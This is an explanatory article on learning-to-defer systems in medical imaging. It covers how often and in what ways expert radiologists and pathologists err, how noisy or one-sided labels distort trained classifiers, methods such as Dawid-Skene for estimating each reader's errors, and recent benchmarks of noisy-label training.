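# Learning from and deferring to fallible experts in medical imaging

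## Expert readers, their errors, and the case for deferral

Clinicians diagnose many diseases by reading images such as X-rays, scans and tissue slides, and computer models now do some of this reading. Engineers usually train these models on thousands of images labeled by clinicians, and many designs hand difficult cases back to a clinician. Researchers call this method *learning to defer*. They train a classifier together with a rule that decides which cases go to a human expert. In some versions, the classifier is already trained and they train only the rule.

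Learning to defer grew out of older work on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 and 1970 studied classifiers that could reject a case for a fixed penalty. El-Yaniv and Wiener later examined the trade-off between how many cases a classifier answers and how accurate it is on them. Neither line of work models what happens to a rejected case. Madras and colleagues changed that in 2018 by including the human expert's decision in the penalty, so that deferring is penalized more when the expert would be wrong than when the expert would be right. *DeferredSeg* (2026), a paper on outlining structures in medical images, describes the result as "expert-aware triage".

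### One chest X-ray, from label to deferral

In a hypothetical case, a man with a long cough has a chest X-ray that shows a faint patch near the top of the left lung. A radiologist, Dr A, reads the film and records no sign of tuberculosis. Her record is an *expert label*, one reader's recorded judgement of an image. Some weeks later, a laboratory grows tuberculosis bacteria from the man's sputum. This culture result differs from Dr A's label. It is the *reference standard* for this film, meaning the best available determination of the truth. In other cases, the reference standard may be a biopsy, later follow-up or a panel's adjudicated reading.

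Suppose the hospital archives the film with Dr A's label and never links it to the laboratory result. Engineers who train a model on the archive will use this film as an example of a lung without tuberculosis. Dr A is then a source of labels, and her mistake has a small effect on what the model learns.

The engineers also need to know when Dr A tends to be right. Their *deferral rule* (many papers call it the rejector), which sends each case either to the model or to an expert, has to weigh her against the model. To estimate her reliability, they collect films she has read and compare her answers with some standard. This film counts against her if the standard is the culture, but in her favour if the standard is the reading of a colleague who also overlooked the patch.

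A year later, another patient arrives with much the same faint patch. The model's output is near the middle of its range, so the deferral rule sends the film to Dr A. This time, whatever she writes becomes the diagnosis. She may well see the patch, but the system has sent her the kind of film she once got wrong, based on a record that may have hidden the error.

Two measures describe how such a system performs. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model decides without an expert. *System accuracy* is the accuracy of all final decisions, whether made by the model or an expert.

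### Random, systematic and shared error

Dr A might have missed the patch because the telephone rang. On another day she would have seen it, and on another film the interruption might have led her to report a shadow that was not there. This is *random error*, which does not tend toward any particular answer and is unrelated to the image or the patient. Or she might always require a dense shadow before she reports tuberculosis, and so repeatedly miss faint disease but seldom raise a false alarm. This is *systematic error*, or bias, which tends toward one answer or occurs more often with particular kinds of image or patient.

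Expert readers differ in how readily they report disease. In *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation*, Tanomkiat, Timsina and colleagues (2026) asked six thoracic radiologists in Thailand, each with at least 15 years of experience, to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, with three readers per film, and checked their readings against sputum smears, cultures or molecular tests. Reader 6 missed 70 of 307 films from patients with tuberculosis and wrongly reported the disease on only 2 of 147 from patients without it. Reader 1 missed 28 of 310 and wrongly reported the disease on 18 of 145. The readers saw different selections of films, which may explain part of the gap, but it looks much more like a difference in their thresholds for reporting disease than a difference in how careful they were. They differed even more on individual findings. Reader 1 reported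 miliary nodules (a scatter of tiny spots) on 51% of films and reader 4 on 1.2%.

*Shared error* is the tendency of two or more experts to be wrong on the same cases. The usual remedy for a fallible reader is a second reader, who helps only to the extent that the two make mistakes on different cases. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* tested ten emergency physicians on CT scans of nine tumours that emergency staff had missed. Each physician found between two and four of the nine. The researchers attributed this to the scans or the setting, not to differences in skill between the physicians. Nine scans are very few, and the researchers had chosen them because somebody had already missed the tumours. Still, formal radiology reports had caught all nine. The emergency physicians shared a weakness that the radiologists did not, so how much error two experts share depends on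 who they are.

### How often expert readers are wrong

The best-known measurement comes from pathology. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, recruited 115 practising pathologists in eight US states. Each read 60 slides from a pool of 240 breast biopsies, one slide per case, with no time limit and without knowing the others' answers. They chose among four diagnoses: benign tissue; atypia, an abnormal growth of cells that raises the risk of later cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts; and invasive cancer. Three internationally recognised breast pathologists set the reference standard by reading every slide separately and then resolving their differences in discussion.

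The pathologists matched the panel in 75.3% of 6,900 readings. This average does not show how their answers varied by true class. Elmore and colleagues' counts, converted to percentages, give that breakdown as a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probability of each answer for each true class. The matrix here pools all 115 readers.

| Panel's diagnosis | Read as benign | Read as atypia | Read as DCIS | Read as invasive |
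|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87.1% | 9.7% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Atypia | 34.7% | 47.8% | 17.1% | 0.4% |
| DCIS | 6.3% | 7.0% | 84.1% | 2.6% |
| Invasive cancer | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 96.1% |

Pathologists almost always recognised invasive cancer. They agreed with the panel on atypia less than half the time, and when they disagreed, they were about twice as likely to choose a milder diagnosis as a more serious one. Random error would not produce that pattern. Misreading atypia as DCIS may lead to surgery, radiation or hormonal treatment that the woman did not need, and failing to recognise it may mean she misses extra surveillance.

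The 75.3% does not measure how often pathologists err in everyday practice. Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose slides so that atypia and DCIS each made up 30% of the set, whereas atypia makes up 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, cautions that the choice of relatively difficult slides may have inflated the error rate. The readers also worked from a single slide per case and could not order further stains or ask a colleague. The individual rows of the table are more reliable than the total, because adding atypia slides changes the average but not how often a pathologist recognises atypia.

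Chest radiology shows a similar spread. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed readings by 140 radiologists of 324 chest X-ray cases, covering 15 kinds of abnormality. When the radiologists worked without AI, their sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities they reported) ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%. Their specificity (the share of absent abnormalities they correctly left out) ranged from 81.5% to 99.2%. Most of them read only 30 cases unaided, so some of the gap between the extremes must be due to chance. Even so, sensitivity varied by about 15 percentage points across the middle half of the radiologists. When a system defers to a radiologist, accuracy on the deferred cases therefore depends considerably on which radiologist reads them.

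Reported error rates in radiology depend partly on how many of the films are abnormal. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, a review, gives an error rate of 33% on films that contain an abnormality and about 4% in ordinary practice, where many films are normal. If one film in eight were abnormal, and readers missed a third of those and made no other mistakes, the overall rate would be about 4%. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that in 60% to 80% of radiological errors, the reader fails to notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. In the rest, the reader sees the abnormality but misjudges it. A radiologist who has noticed nothing has no particular reason to feel unsure, which limits what anyone can learn by asking how confident she is.

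### Disagreement between readers and error against a standard

Many studies of expert reading have no biopsy or culture to check against and instead measure how often readers agree. Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy because it also depends on whether readers make the same mistakes. Two readers who answer yes or no, and are each wrong on 10% of films, agree on 82% of films if their mistakes are independent (both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%). If they are wrong on exactly the same films, they agree on 100%, although each is still 90% accurate. This second situation is worse despite the perfect agreement, because the second reader adds nothing.

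Researchers often correct agreement for luck with a statistic called kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two readers would reach by chance if each kept giving the same proportions of answers but without regard to the film. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The correction can be large. In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, clinicians and radiologists gave the same verdict, normal or abnormal, on 87.9% of 240 chest X-rays, and yet kappa was only 0.59. Working backwards through the formula puts chance agreement at about 70%. Kappa removes luck from the comparison. It cannot remove shared error, because readers who make the same mistake look exactly like readers who are both right.

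Tanomkiat and colleagues measured agreement and accuracy on the same films. Kappa for findings consistent with tuberculosis was 0.67, which by convention counts as substantial agreement, and the six readers' accuracy against the microbiological tests ranged from 84.1% to 90.1%. Readers recorded the film as unremarkable in 156 of 2,040 readings of films from patients with confirmed tuberculosis. Comparing the readers only with one another could not have revealed these misses. Some of those films may show nothing that any radiologist could find, in which case careful readers will agree on the wrong answer.

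A panel's diagnosis carries more weight than simple agreement between readers, but it is not established truth. Elmore and colleagues' three experts, reading alone, were unanimous on 75% of the slides, and their separate readings matched the diagnosis they later reached together 90.3% of the time (80% for atypia). On 17 of the 240 slides, the panel was initially split and its final diagnosis differed from the one most participants gave. Substituting the participants' most common diagnosis on those slides, or leaving the slides out, changed the results little. Elmore and colleagues also state that they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. The 48% for atypia therefore compares participants with three respected colleagues, and one may doubt whether the true boundary between atypia and neighbouring diagnoses is any sharper. This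 matters beyond pathology because researchers who study mammograms commonly use the biopsy result as their reference standard, and that result is itself somebody's reading of a slide.

### Why hand cases to a person

One reason to have a model defer hard cases to experts, despite their errors, is to save clinicians' time. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) starts from the volume of images that clinicians must read and the delays in care when they fall behind. If a model reads the easy films, clinicians have more time for the rest. Using a model as an alarm on every film may not save that time, because a model with high sensitivity and low specificity raises many false alarms that clinicians must check. The paper also considers nights and weekends, when the clinician on duty may not have the right speciality.

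A model's mistakes also cause harm, some more than others. A patient whose tuberculosis is missed may infect other people, whereas a false alarm leads to a sputum test and some worry. Having a person read the doubtful films is meant to catch the more harmful mistakes without paying someone to read every film.

The case for deferral rests on accountability as well as accuracy. In 2020 VentureBeat reported on an early deferral system for chest X-rays from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose researchers said it did 8% better than experts alone at recognising an enlarged heart. They had tested it only with simulated experts, programs whose error rates the researchers choose. David Sontag, who led the team, named "issues of trust and accountability" among the obstacles to full automation in clinics. Even where a radiologist is no more accurate than the model, a patient harmed by a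 wrong reading can ask the radiologist to explain it, and the hospital knows who signed the report.

In the European Union there is also a legal reason. Most medical devices that incorporate AI count as high-risk under the AI Act and must meet requirements that include human oversight, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Digital omnibus and AI Act updates key implications for medtech*. Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use and can disregard or override their output. These duties do not bind device makers yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI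 enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms the new date for medical devices and notes that the Act applies in addition to the existing device regulations.

Article 14 should not be read as requiring deferral. A deferral system gives a clinician the final decision only on the deferred cases. No one has to review the other films, so a hospital that wants oversight of those must arrange it separately, for instance by auditing a sample.

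These reasons also conflict. Saving time favours high coverage, accountability favours having a person on every case, and a manufacturer might satisfy the law with a clinician who makes the diagnoses worse. In practice, they share a further claim that a person at the end of the process makes the system safer, which can be tested with evidence on outcomes.

### The safeguard argument

A little algebra shows what the claim needs. Let $c$ be coverage. Let $m_K$ and $m_D$ be the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps and on the cases it defers, and let $e_K$ and $e_D$ be the expert's accuracy on the same two groups. System accuracy is

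$$S = c\,m_K + (1-c)\,e_D.$$

The model working alone would score $c\,m_K + (1-c)\,m_D$, so deferral improves on it by $(1-c)(e_D - m_D)$. Similarly, deferral improves on the expert working alone by $c\,(m_K - e_K)$. Whether deferral helps therefore depends on who does better on each group of cases, not on either party's overall accuracy.

An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. A model and a radiologist each read 1,000 films and each get 900 right. The model keeps 700 films, on which it is right 672 times, and defers 300, on which it would have been right 228 times, or 76%. If the radiologist is right on 90% of the deferred films, the system gets 942 of 1,000. If those films are as hard for her as for the model and she too manages 76%, the system gets 900, and the hospital has gained nothing in accuracy by calling her. At 70% it gets 882, fewer than either would have reached alone.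 Her overall accuracy is 90% throughout. (Counting errors by their cost would change the sums, since a missed cancer and a false alarm weigh the same here, but the comparison would have the same form.)

For deferral to work as a safeguard, then, four things have to be true.

1. The system recognises the cases it is likely to get wrong. A mistake the model makes with confidence stays among the cases it keeps, where no clinician sees it. A rule that picked films at random would gain nothing in the example above, however diligent the radiologist.

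2. The expert is more often right than the model on those cases. This is far from automatic, because human readers have trouble with hard cases too. Elmore and colleagues' pathologists matched the panel on 81% of the readings they rated easier and 62% of those they rated harder; where they reported less confidence the figure was 60%, against 79% elsewhere. In *Inter-Reader Variability in the Classification of Pneumoconiosis*, three readers of 576 chest X-rays of Zimbabwean gold miners agreed well on normal lungs and on advanced dust disease, and most of their disagreement fell on early disease. If a model also struggles with early disease, it will defer just the films on which the experts are weakest.

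3. The expert's accuracy was measured against the truth. An estimate that rests on colleagues' readings credits the expert with every error the colleagues share. In the algebra it inflates $e_D$, and the deferral rule then sends her cases that the model would have read better.

4. The expert reads deferred cases as well as the cases on which her accuracy was measured. She may be tired or reading at the end of a shift, the patients may come from a group she reads less accurately, or the deferral itself may change how she looks at the film. And the mix of cases will almost certainly differ, because a deferral rule exists to select unusual ones.

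Case mix alone can change which reader is more accurate, as the two Thai readers show. In Tanomkiat and colleagues' study, about two thirds of the readings were of films from patients with tuberculosis, and reader 1 was more accurate than reader 6 (89.9% against 84.1%). The study cites a national survey that found 242 cases of tuberculosis per 100,000 Thai adults. If each reader screened 100,000 such adults with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the study, reader 1 would miss about 22 patients and raise some 12,400 false alarms, for an accuracy near 88%. Reader 6 would miss about 55 patients and raise roughly 1,400 false alarms, for an accuracy near 99%. Accuracy alone cannot settle which reader a clinic should prefer, because the choice depends on how the clinic weighs 33 more missed patients against 11,000 more needless follow-up tests. The calculation is also optimistic for both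 readers, since it assumes that their error rates would be the same in screening as in a curated study.

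## What a model learns from noisy or biased labels

A classifier trained on expert labels learns to predict how experts would label an image. If the experts are often wrong, the model's answers get worse, in a way that depends on whether the errors are mostly in one direction. A short calculation for a yes-or-no finding shows the difference.

### Random and one-sided error

In a group of films that look alike to the model, let $p$ be the share of patients who have the disease and $q$ the share of films labeled positive. Given enough films, ordinary training brings the model's output for the group close to $q$.

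Suppose readers write the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever the film shows. Positive labels then come partly from patients with the disease whom the readers got right, and partly from patients without it whom they got wrong:

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

When $p$ is one half, so is $q$, for any value of $e$. As long as $e$ is below one half, $q$ also rises with $p$, so the model's output crosses 50% at the same point as the true chance of disease. But label errors pull the outputs toward 50%. With $e = 0.2$, a film with a 90% chance of disease gets an output of 0.74. This is a problem in a deferral system, because a rule that sends uncertain-looking films to a clinician will send more of them.

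Now suppose readers never raise a false alarm but miss a fraction $r$ of the patients who have the disease. Then

$$q = (1-r)\,p,$$

which passes one half only when $p$ exceeds $1/(2(1-r))$. With $r = 0.3$, that point is about 0.71. A film with a 65% chance of disease gets an output of about 0.46, and the model calls it negative. Once readers miss half of the patients or more, the model calls nothing positive, however obvious the disease.

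Most readers make both kinds of mistake. If they also report disease in a fraction $s$ of healthy patients, then $q = s + (1-r-s)\,p$. Of the two Thai radiologists compared earlier, reader 6 missed many patients and raised few false alarms. A model trained only on reader 6's labels would call a film positive when the chance of tuberculosis passed about 64%, while one trained only on reader 1's labels would do so at about 48%. Even if each model learned its reader's labelling perfectly, the two would disagree about every film between those thresholds.

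If engineers know $r$ and $s$, they can easily correct for this by moving the cut-off. With $r = 0.3$ and no false alarms, they would call a film positive when the output passes 0.35. This works because $q$ still rises with $p$, so the model ranks films correctly even though its outputs are too low.

The repair fails if the error rate varies from film to film. Dr A misses faint patches more often than dense ones. Suppose films with a certain faint patch have an 80% chance of tuberculosis and she misses 70% of those tuberculosis cases, while films with a certain dense shadow have a 60% chance and she misses 10%. The model then outputs 0.24 for the faint patch and 0.54 for the dense shadow. It ranks the faint patch lower even though tuberculosis is more likely there, and no single cut-off can correct that ranking.

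These formulas also assume unlimited training films. Random error multiplies the difference between groups by $1-2e$, so $e = 0.25$ halves the difference, and the model needs roughly four times as many films to learn it equally well. A large network with too few films may instead memorise individual wrong labels.

### Experiments with added errors

Several research groups have tested this by deliberately adding errors to good labels. Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, compared random and one-sided errors on children's chest X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou. They drew 500 normal films and 500 showing pneumonia for training and treated the supplied labels as correct. They flipped 5% to 25% of the labels in each class for random error, and 10% to 50% of the labels in only one class for one-sided error, so that the total number of wrong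 labels matched. They trained a small standard network five times on each version and tested it on 624 films with the original labels.

They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher output to a randomly chosen film with disease than to a randomly chosen film without it. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%. The network's AUC fell from 79% to 65% as label errors increased, dropping by a little under half a percentage point for each percentage point of wrong labels. The rate of loss did not differ significantly between random errors, false positives and false negatives.

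The direction of label error can matter even when it hardly changes AUC, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks films. By the calculation above, uniform one-sided error moves the decision point without changing the ranking. In the harshest false-negative condition, half of the children with pneumonia had a negative label. A network that learned those labels faithfully would call almost no film positive at the usual 50% cut-off, and its AUC would not reveal this. Hibi and colleagues attribute the losses they did measure to overfitting, and the small training set is probably the cause.

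Their remedy fits that explanation. They trained a second network with an added penalty for giving different outputs for two randomly flipped copies of the same film, which makes individual films harder to memorise. Its AUC stayed between 75% and 84%. Random errors and false negatives no longer lowered the AUC significantly, but false positives still did.

In this experiment, a computer chose the wrong labels at random within each class, whereas real readers err more on difficult films. Hibi and colleagues also describe the validation labels they used to tune the second network inconsistently, as corrupted in one passage and clean in another. If the labels were clean, the network had help that a hospital with only fallible labels could not provide. The researchers did not expect the same success with a bias that all readers share, which they called "near impossible" to correct.

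An earlier study found that the tolerable amount of error was far lower. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained a chest X-ray network to separate normal from abnormal films. They used 15,783 films from two South Korean hospitals, where a radiologist with more than 20 years of experience had checked each film against a CT scan. They also used equally large sets from two public collections, one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one from Stanford called CheXpert. Software had extracted the labels in both public collections from radiologists' written reports. They flipped a growing share of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. The table shows the fall in AUC, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with no flipping.

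| Training labels flipped | CT-confirmed films | NIH | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| 2% | 0.097 | −0.020 | 0.003 |
| 8% | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 16% | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 32% | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

On the CT-confirmed films the fall was statistically significant from 2% upward. On the public films it was not significant until 32%.

Jang and colleagues argued that a few more errors in the public collections made little difference because the labels were already so poor. They asked three physicians to re-read 100 films from each collection, and the physicians agreed with the recorded label on 61% to 84% of them. A thoracic radiologist read 200 films from each collection twice and agreed with 65% to 81% of the labels. Some errors clearly arose because the software could label a film "no finding" when its report contained the phrase "no interval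 change", which means that an old abnormality is still there.

Poor labels in the test set also hide damage. If the two classes are equally common and a fraction $e$ of test labels is wrong at random, the measured AUC is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-2e)\,(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

When a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a real fall in performance from 0.95 to 0.85 is measured as a fall from 0.725 to 0.675, half its true size. Extraction errors are also not random. The same software labelled the training and test films, so a network that learns the software's errors scores higher for repeating them.

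The 2% figure is less reliable than the general point. One flipped label in a hundred should barely affect a network, and Hibi and colleagues' network lost only about half a percentage point of AUC for that much error, against 8 points here. The loss was also smaller at 32% noise than at 16%. Jang and colleagues trained for only 20 passes through the data and called for repeated training runs in future work, so differences between runs may explain much of the pattern. Some of the printed statistics are also inconsistent. On CheXpert, a fall of 0.048 is far from significant while a fall of 0.028 is highly significant. The study gives good reason to distrust noise experiments on public labels, but it does not establish a safe level of noise.

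### Estimating each reader's errors

If several readers label the same films, engineers can try to find and correct errors before or during training. The simplest method is majority vote, but it gives careful and careless readers equal weight and ignores the direction in which each tends to err.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a better method in 1979, long before neural networks read X-rays. It estimates the true answers and a confusion matrix for each reader together, although it knows neither at the start. It uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between the two unknowns:

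1. Guess the true class of every film, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth. Count how often each reader gave each answer for each class, which yields a confusion matrix per reader, and count how common each class is.
3. Use these matrices to work out afresh how probable each class is for each film.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each film fractionally according to its probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

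Step 3 is Bayes' rule. Write $\pi_k$ for the share of films in class $k$, and $a^{(r)}_{k\ell}$ for the probability that reader $r$ gives answer $\ell$ when the true class is $k$. If reader $r$ gave answer $\ell_r$, then

$$P(\text{class } k \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_r a^{(r)}_{k\,\ell_r}.$$

Multiplying the readers' probabilities assumes that, among films of the same true class, one reader's mistakes have nothing to do with another's.

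An invented example shows the benefit of the method. Three readers each read 1,000 films, 300 of them from patients with tuberculosis. Reader A recognises 70% of the patients with tuberculosis and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Readers B and C each recognise 80% and raise false alarms on 20%. If they err independently, their answers should be distributed as follows.

| Answers | Films | With tuberculosis | Majority vote | Probability from Dawid–Skene |
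|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three yes | 135 | 134 | Yes | 99.8% |
| A yes, B and C split | 69 | 67 | Yes | 97% |
| A yes, B and C no | 13 | 8 | No | 65% |
| A no, B and C yes | 85 | 58 | Yes | 68% |
| A no, B and C split | 251 | 29 | No | 11% |
| All three no | 447 | 4 | No | 0.8% |

The algorithm is given only the first two columns. It starts from the majority vote and calculates that B and C each recognise 88% of patients. This estimate is too high because B's and C's own votes help determine the majority. Even so, the first count shows that A almost never says yes alone. For the 13 films where A alone says yes, the estimated probability of tuberculosis rises from zero to 25% after one round and 34% after two, and eventually settles at 65%. By then the estimates for B and C have fallen to the correct 80%.

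The final labels are only slightly better than majority vote, correct on about 933 films instead of 929. The larger gain is in the confusion matrices, which a deferral rule uses to predict when a reader will be right. Majority vote had overstated the readers' accuracy.

Dawid and Skene's method ignores the images themselves, and it needs several readers per film, which hospitals can seldom afford. Later researchers therefore added an image classifier to the method. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) simplified this approach by training the classifier and the confusion matrices together. For image $x$, the classifier gives a probability $p_\theta(k \mid x)$ for each true class. Multiplying these by a reader's confusion matrix gives the probability of each answer from that reader. Training adjusts the classifier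 and the matrices to make the readers' actual answers as probable as possible. Because the classifier learns patterns shared across films, one label per film can be enough.

Fitting the readers' answers is not enough, however. Take one reader who misses 30% of patients. A classifier that outputs the true $p$, combined with a matrix that records the 30% misses, explains her labels perfectly. So does a classifier that outputs $0.7p$, combined with a matrix saying that she never errs. The second solution has simply learned her bias. Tanno and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the sum of each matrix's diagonal, the probabilities of a correct answer:

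$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i,r} \log \sum_k p_\theta(k \mid x_i)\, a^{(r)}_{k\,\ell_{ir}} \;+\; \lambda \sum_r \sum_k a^{(r)}_{kk}.$$

Here $\ell_{ir}$ is reader $r$'s label for image $i$, the first sum covers only labels that exist, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the example, the diagonal adds up to 1.7 for the matrix with the reader's true error rates and 2 for the matrix that shows no errors, so the penalty favours the first. In effect, the method attributes as much error to the readers as their labels allow.

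Tanno and colleagues proved that this recovers the correct matrices if readers err independently of one another and their errors depend only on the image's true class. Averaged over the readers, the probability of giving each label must also be higher for images of that class than for images of any other class.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with four simulated readers who were right only 45% of the time on average. When all four labelled every image, the method reached 81.2% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for an earlier EM method and 52.3% for a plain network trained on majority votes. With one label per image, the figures were 77.7%, 53.4% and 36.0% respectively. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so most of the gain came from giving each reader a separate matrix. On handwritten digits, accuracy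 fell steeply when the readers didn't meet the condition on average correctness.

Tanno and colleagues also tested the method on ultrasound images of the heart, each showing one of six standard views. Six sonographers and two people without training labeled 240,000 training images. The estimated matrices distinguished the sonographers from the untrained pair and showed which two views even sonographers confused. For ground truth, the researchers used only images on which three more experienced sonographers agreed. This probably excluded many difficult images, where readers are most likely to violate the assumption that errors do not depend on the image. Tanno and colleagues acknowledged this assumption as a limitation, since most disagreement between readers arises in difficult cases.

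### Errors that every reader shares

In the example, about four of the 447 films that all three readers called negative came from patients with tuberculosis. Laboratory cultures, which nobody has ordered, might find tuberculosis in another 50 of these patients, all with films on which A, B and C see nothing. In that case, reader A's true sensitivity would be 60%, not 70%, and that of B and C would be 69%, not 80%.

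The recorded answers are the same in both situations, so the algorithm again gives sensitivities of 70% and 80%. No other calculation on these answers can distinguish the two situations.

Adding the images does not solve the problem either. If the 50 films share a visible feature, a classifier will learn that films with this feature are negative, because all 50 are labeled negative. It will then confidently classify a new film with the same feature as negative, without deferring to a clinician. If the feature does make the model uncertain, the film goes to a clinician, but she is no better placed to catch the disease if she is one of the readers who supplied the labels.

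Outside evidence can distinguish the two situations, even if it covers only some of the films. If the hospital ordered cultures for 50 patients chosen at random from the 447, it would expect fewer than one positive result in the first situation and about six in the second. Hibi and colleagues recommend having the readers reach a consensus on a small sample of films and testing the model on it. This catches mistakes by individual readers, but if the readers all tend to make the same error, their consensus will repeat it.

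### Noisy-label methods since 2025

By the mid-2020s researchers had dozens of methods for training on faulty labels, most of them developed on everyday photographs. In December 2025, Ma, Hou and colleagues compared ten of these methods with plain training on seven medical datasets in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. Four datasets had artificial label errors, and the other three, DRTiD, Kaggle DR+ and CheXpert, had errors from actual medical labelling. DRTiD is a set of retinal photographs labelled for the severity of diabetic eye disease, with training labels from community health workers and test labels from an expert consensus. The labels in Kaggle DR+ also grade diabetic eye disease. CheXpert's training labels came from written reports, and its test labels came from eight radiologists.

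The table shows the accuracy of plain training and five of the ten methods, averaged over the last five passes through the training data. The first column gives results for tissue images when half of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on what each image looked like.

| Method | Artificial errors | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 56.5% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
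| SCE (altered loss function) | 56.2% | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |
| CDR (restricts memorising) | 59.1% | 50.8% | 67.9% | 38.0% |
| VolMinNet (one confusion matrix for all labels) | 54.0% | 47.5% | 54.2% | 28.6% |
| Co-teaching (drops suspect labels) | 86.5% | 38.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| DivideMix (replaces suspect labels) | 82.4% | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% |

Co-teaching and DivideMix did very well on artificial label errors but worse than plain training on all three real datasets. Both methods treat labels as suspect when the images are hard for the network to fit, and this is also true of images of rare diseases. Ma and colleagues found that, on a set of skin images, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training and then never recognised either class. On DRTiD, it failed completely on the two most severe of the five grades.

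Stopping training early may help as much as any of these methods, because networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. On DRTiD, when Ma and colleagues picked the stopping point by accuracy on held-out images with the same faulty kind of label, plain training scored 59.4% and the best of the ten methods scored 55.1%. Several methods beat plain training on CheXpert by this measure, but the DRTiD result should still make a hospital wary of adopting a complicated method based on artificial tests.

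None of the ten methods models individual readers, so the benchmark does not show how well Tanno and colleagues' approach works. It also omits methods designed specifically for medical images because they had no public code.

Ma and colleagues' handling of CheXpert also contains a one-sided error. They followed common practice and counted a finding as absent in training whenever the report was uncertain about it, while the test labels count "uncertain likely" as present. This raises $r$. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, instead kept the uncertainty by turning phrases such as "probable" and "cannot be excluded" into a seven-step score. They trained toward graded targets, such as 71% for a moderately confident positive and 50% for a finding the radiologist left open. They report that their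 method had the highest AUC of ten methods on 13 of 14 chest findings.

The evidence for this approach is still thin. Zhang and colleagues describe no reference standard apart from the reports, so a higher AUC may mean only that the model predicts radiologists' wording better. Graded labels also cannot help with most radiological errors, because the reader notices nothing and so records no doubt.

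Labels for *segmentation*, the outlining of organs or tumours, can go wrong in more ways, because readers draw different edges, overlook a structure or misname it. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) studied six datasets with real disagreements of this kind, using federated training, in which hospitals build a model together without exchanging images. In five of the datasets, the faulty label for an image was one randomly chosen reader's outline, and the clean label combined all readers' outlines.

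With standard federated training, replacing clean labels with faulty ones lowered overlap with the clean outlines by 1.5 to 7.1 points out of 100. The largest drops were on eye images (93.2 to 86.1) and lung nodules (56.4 to 49.5). Of the four special methods that Bujotzek and colleagues tested, FedSelect ranked highest overall, but standard training remained highly competitive and only some of the gains over it were statistically significant. In those five datasets, the comparison cannot reveal errors that all the readers share, such as drawing tumours too small, because the clean outlines come from the same readers as the faulty ones.

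Another approach aims to use readers' time better by collecting extra opinions only on difficult cases. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first collects labels from two readers, preferring those it estimates to be accurate. It then calculates how probable the leading answer is and adds another reader if that probability is below a chosen threshold. After each case, it updates every reader's estimated accuracy with the EM algorithm, so it needs no films with known answers.

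If two readers who are each right 80% of the time agree on a yes-or-no question, the method calculates the probability that they are right as $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.2^2)$, or 94%. If they disagree, each answer has a 50% probability of being right. With a threshold of 90%, the method would stop after two readers if they agree and use a third reader if they disagree.

Bary and colleagues report that when members of the public judged the sentiment of tweets about the weather, the method needed an average of 6 opinions per tweet, instead of 12, to reach 88% accuracy. Their only medical test used six neural networks in place of pathologists to read brain tumour slides, so nobody yet knows how much time the method would save clinicians. Because a full confusion matrix would take more cases to estimate, the method gives each reader a single accuracy figure, so it cannot distinguish a reader who misses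 disease from one who raises false alarms.

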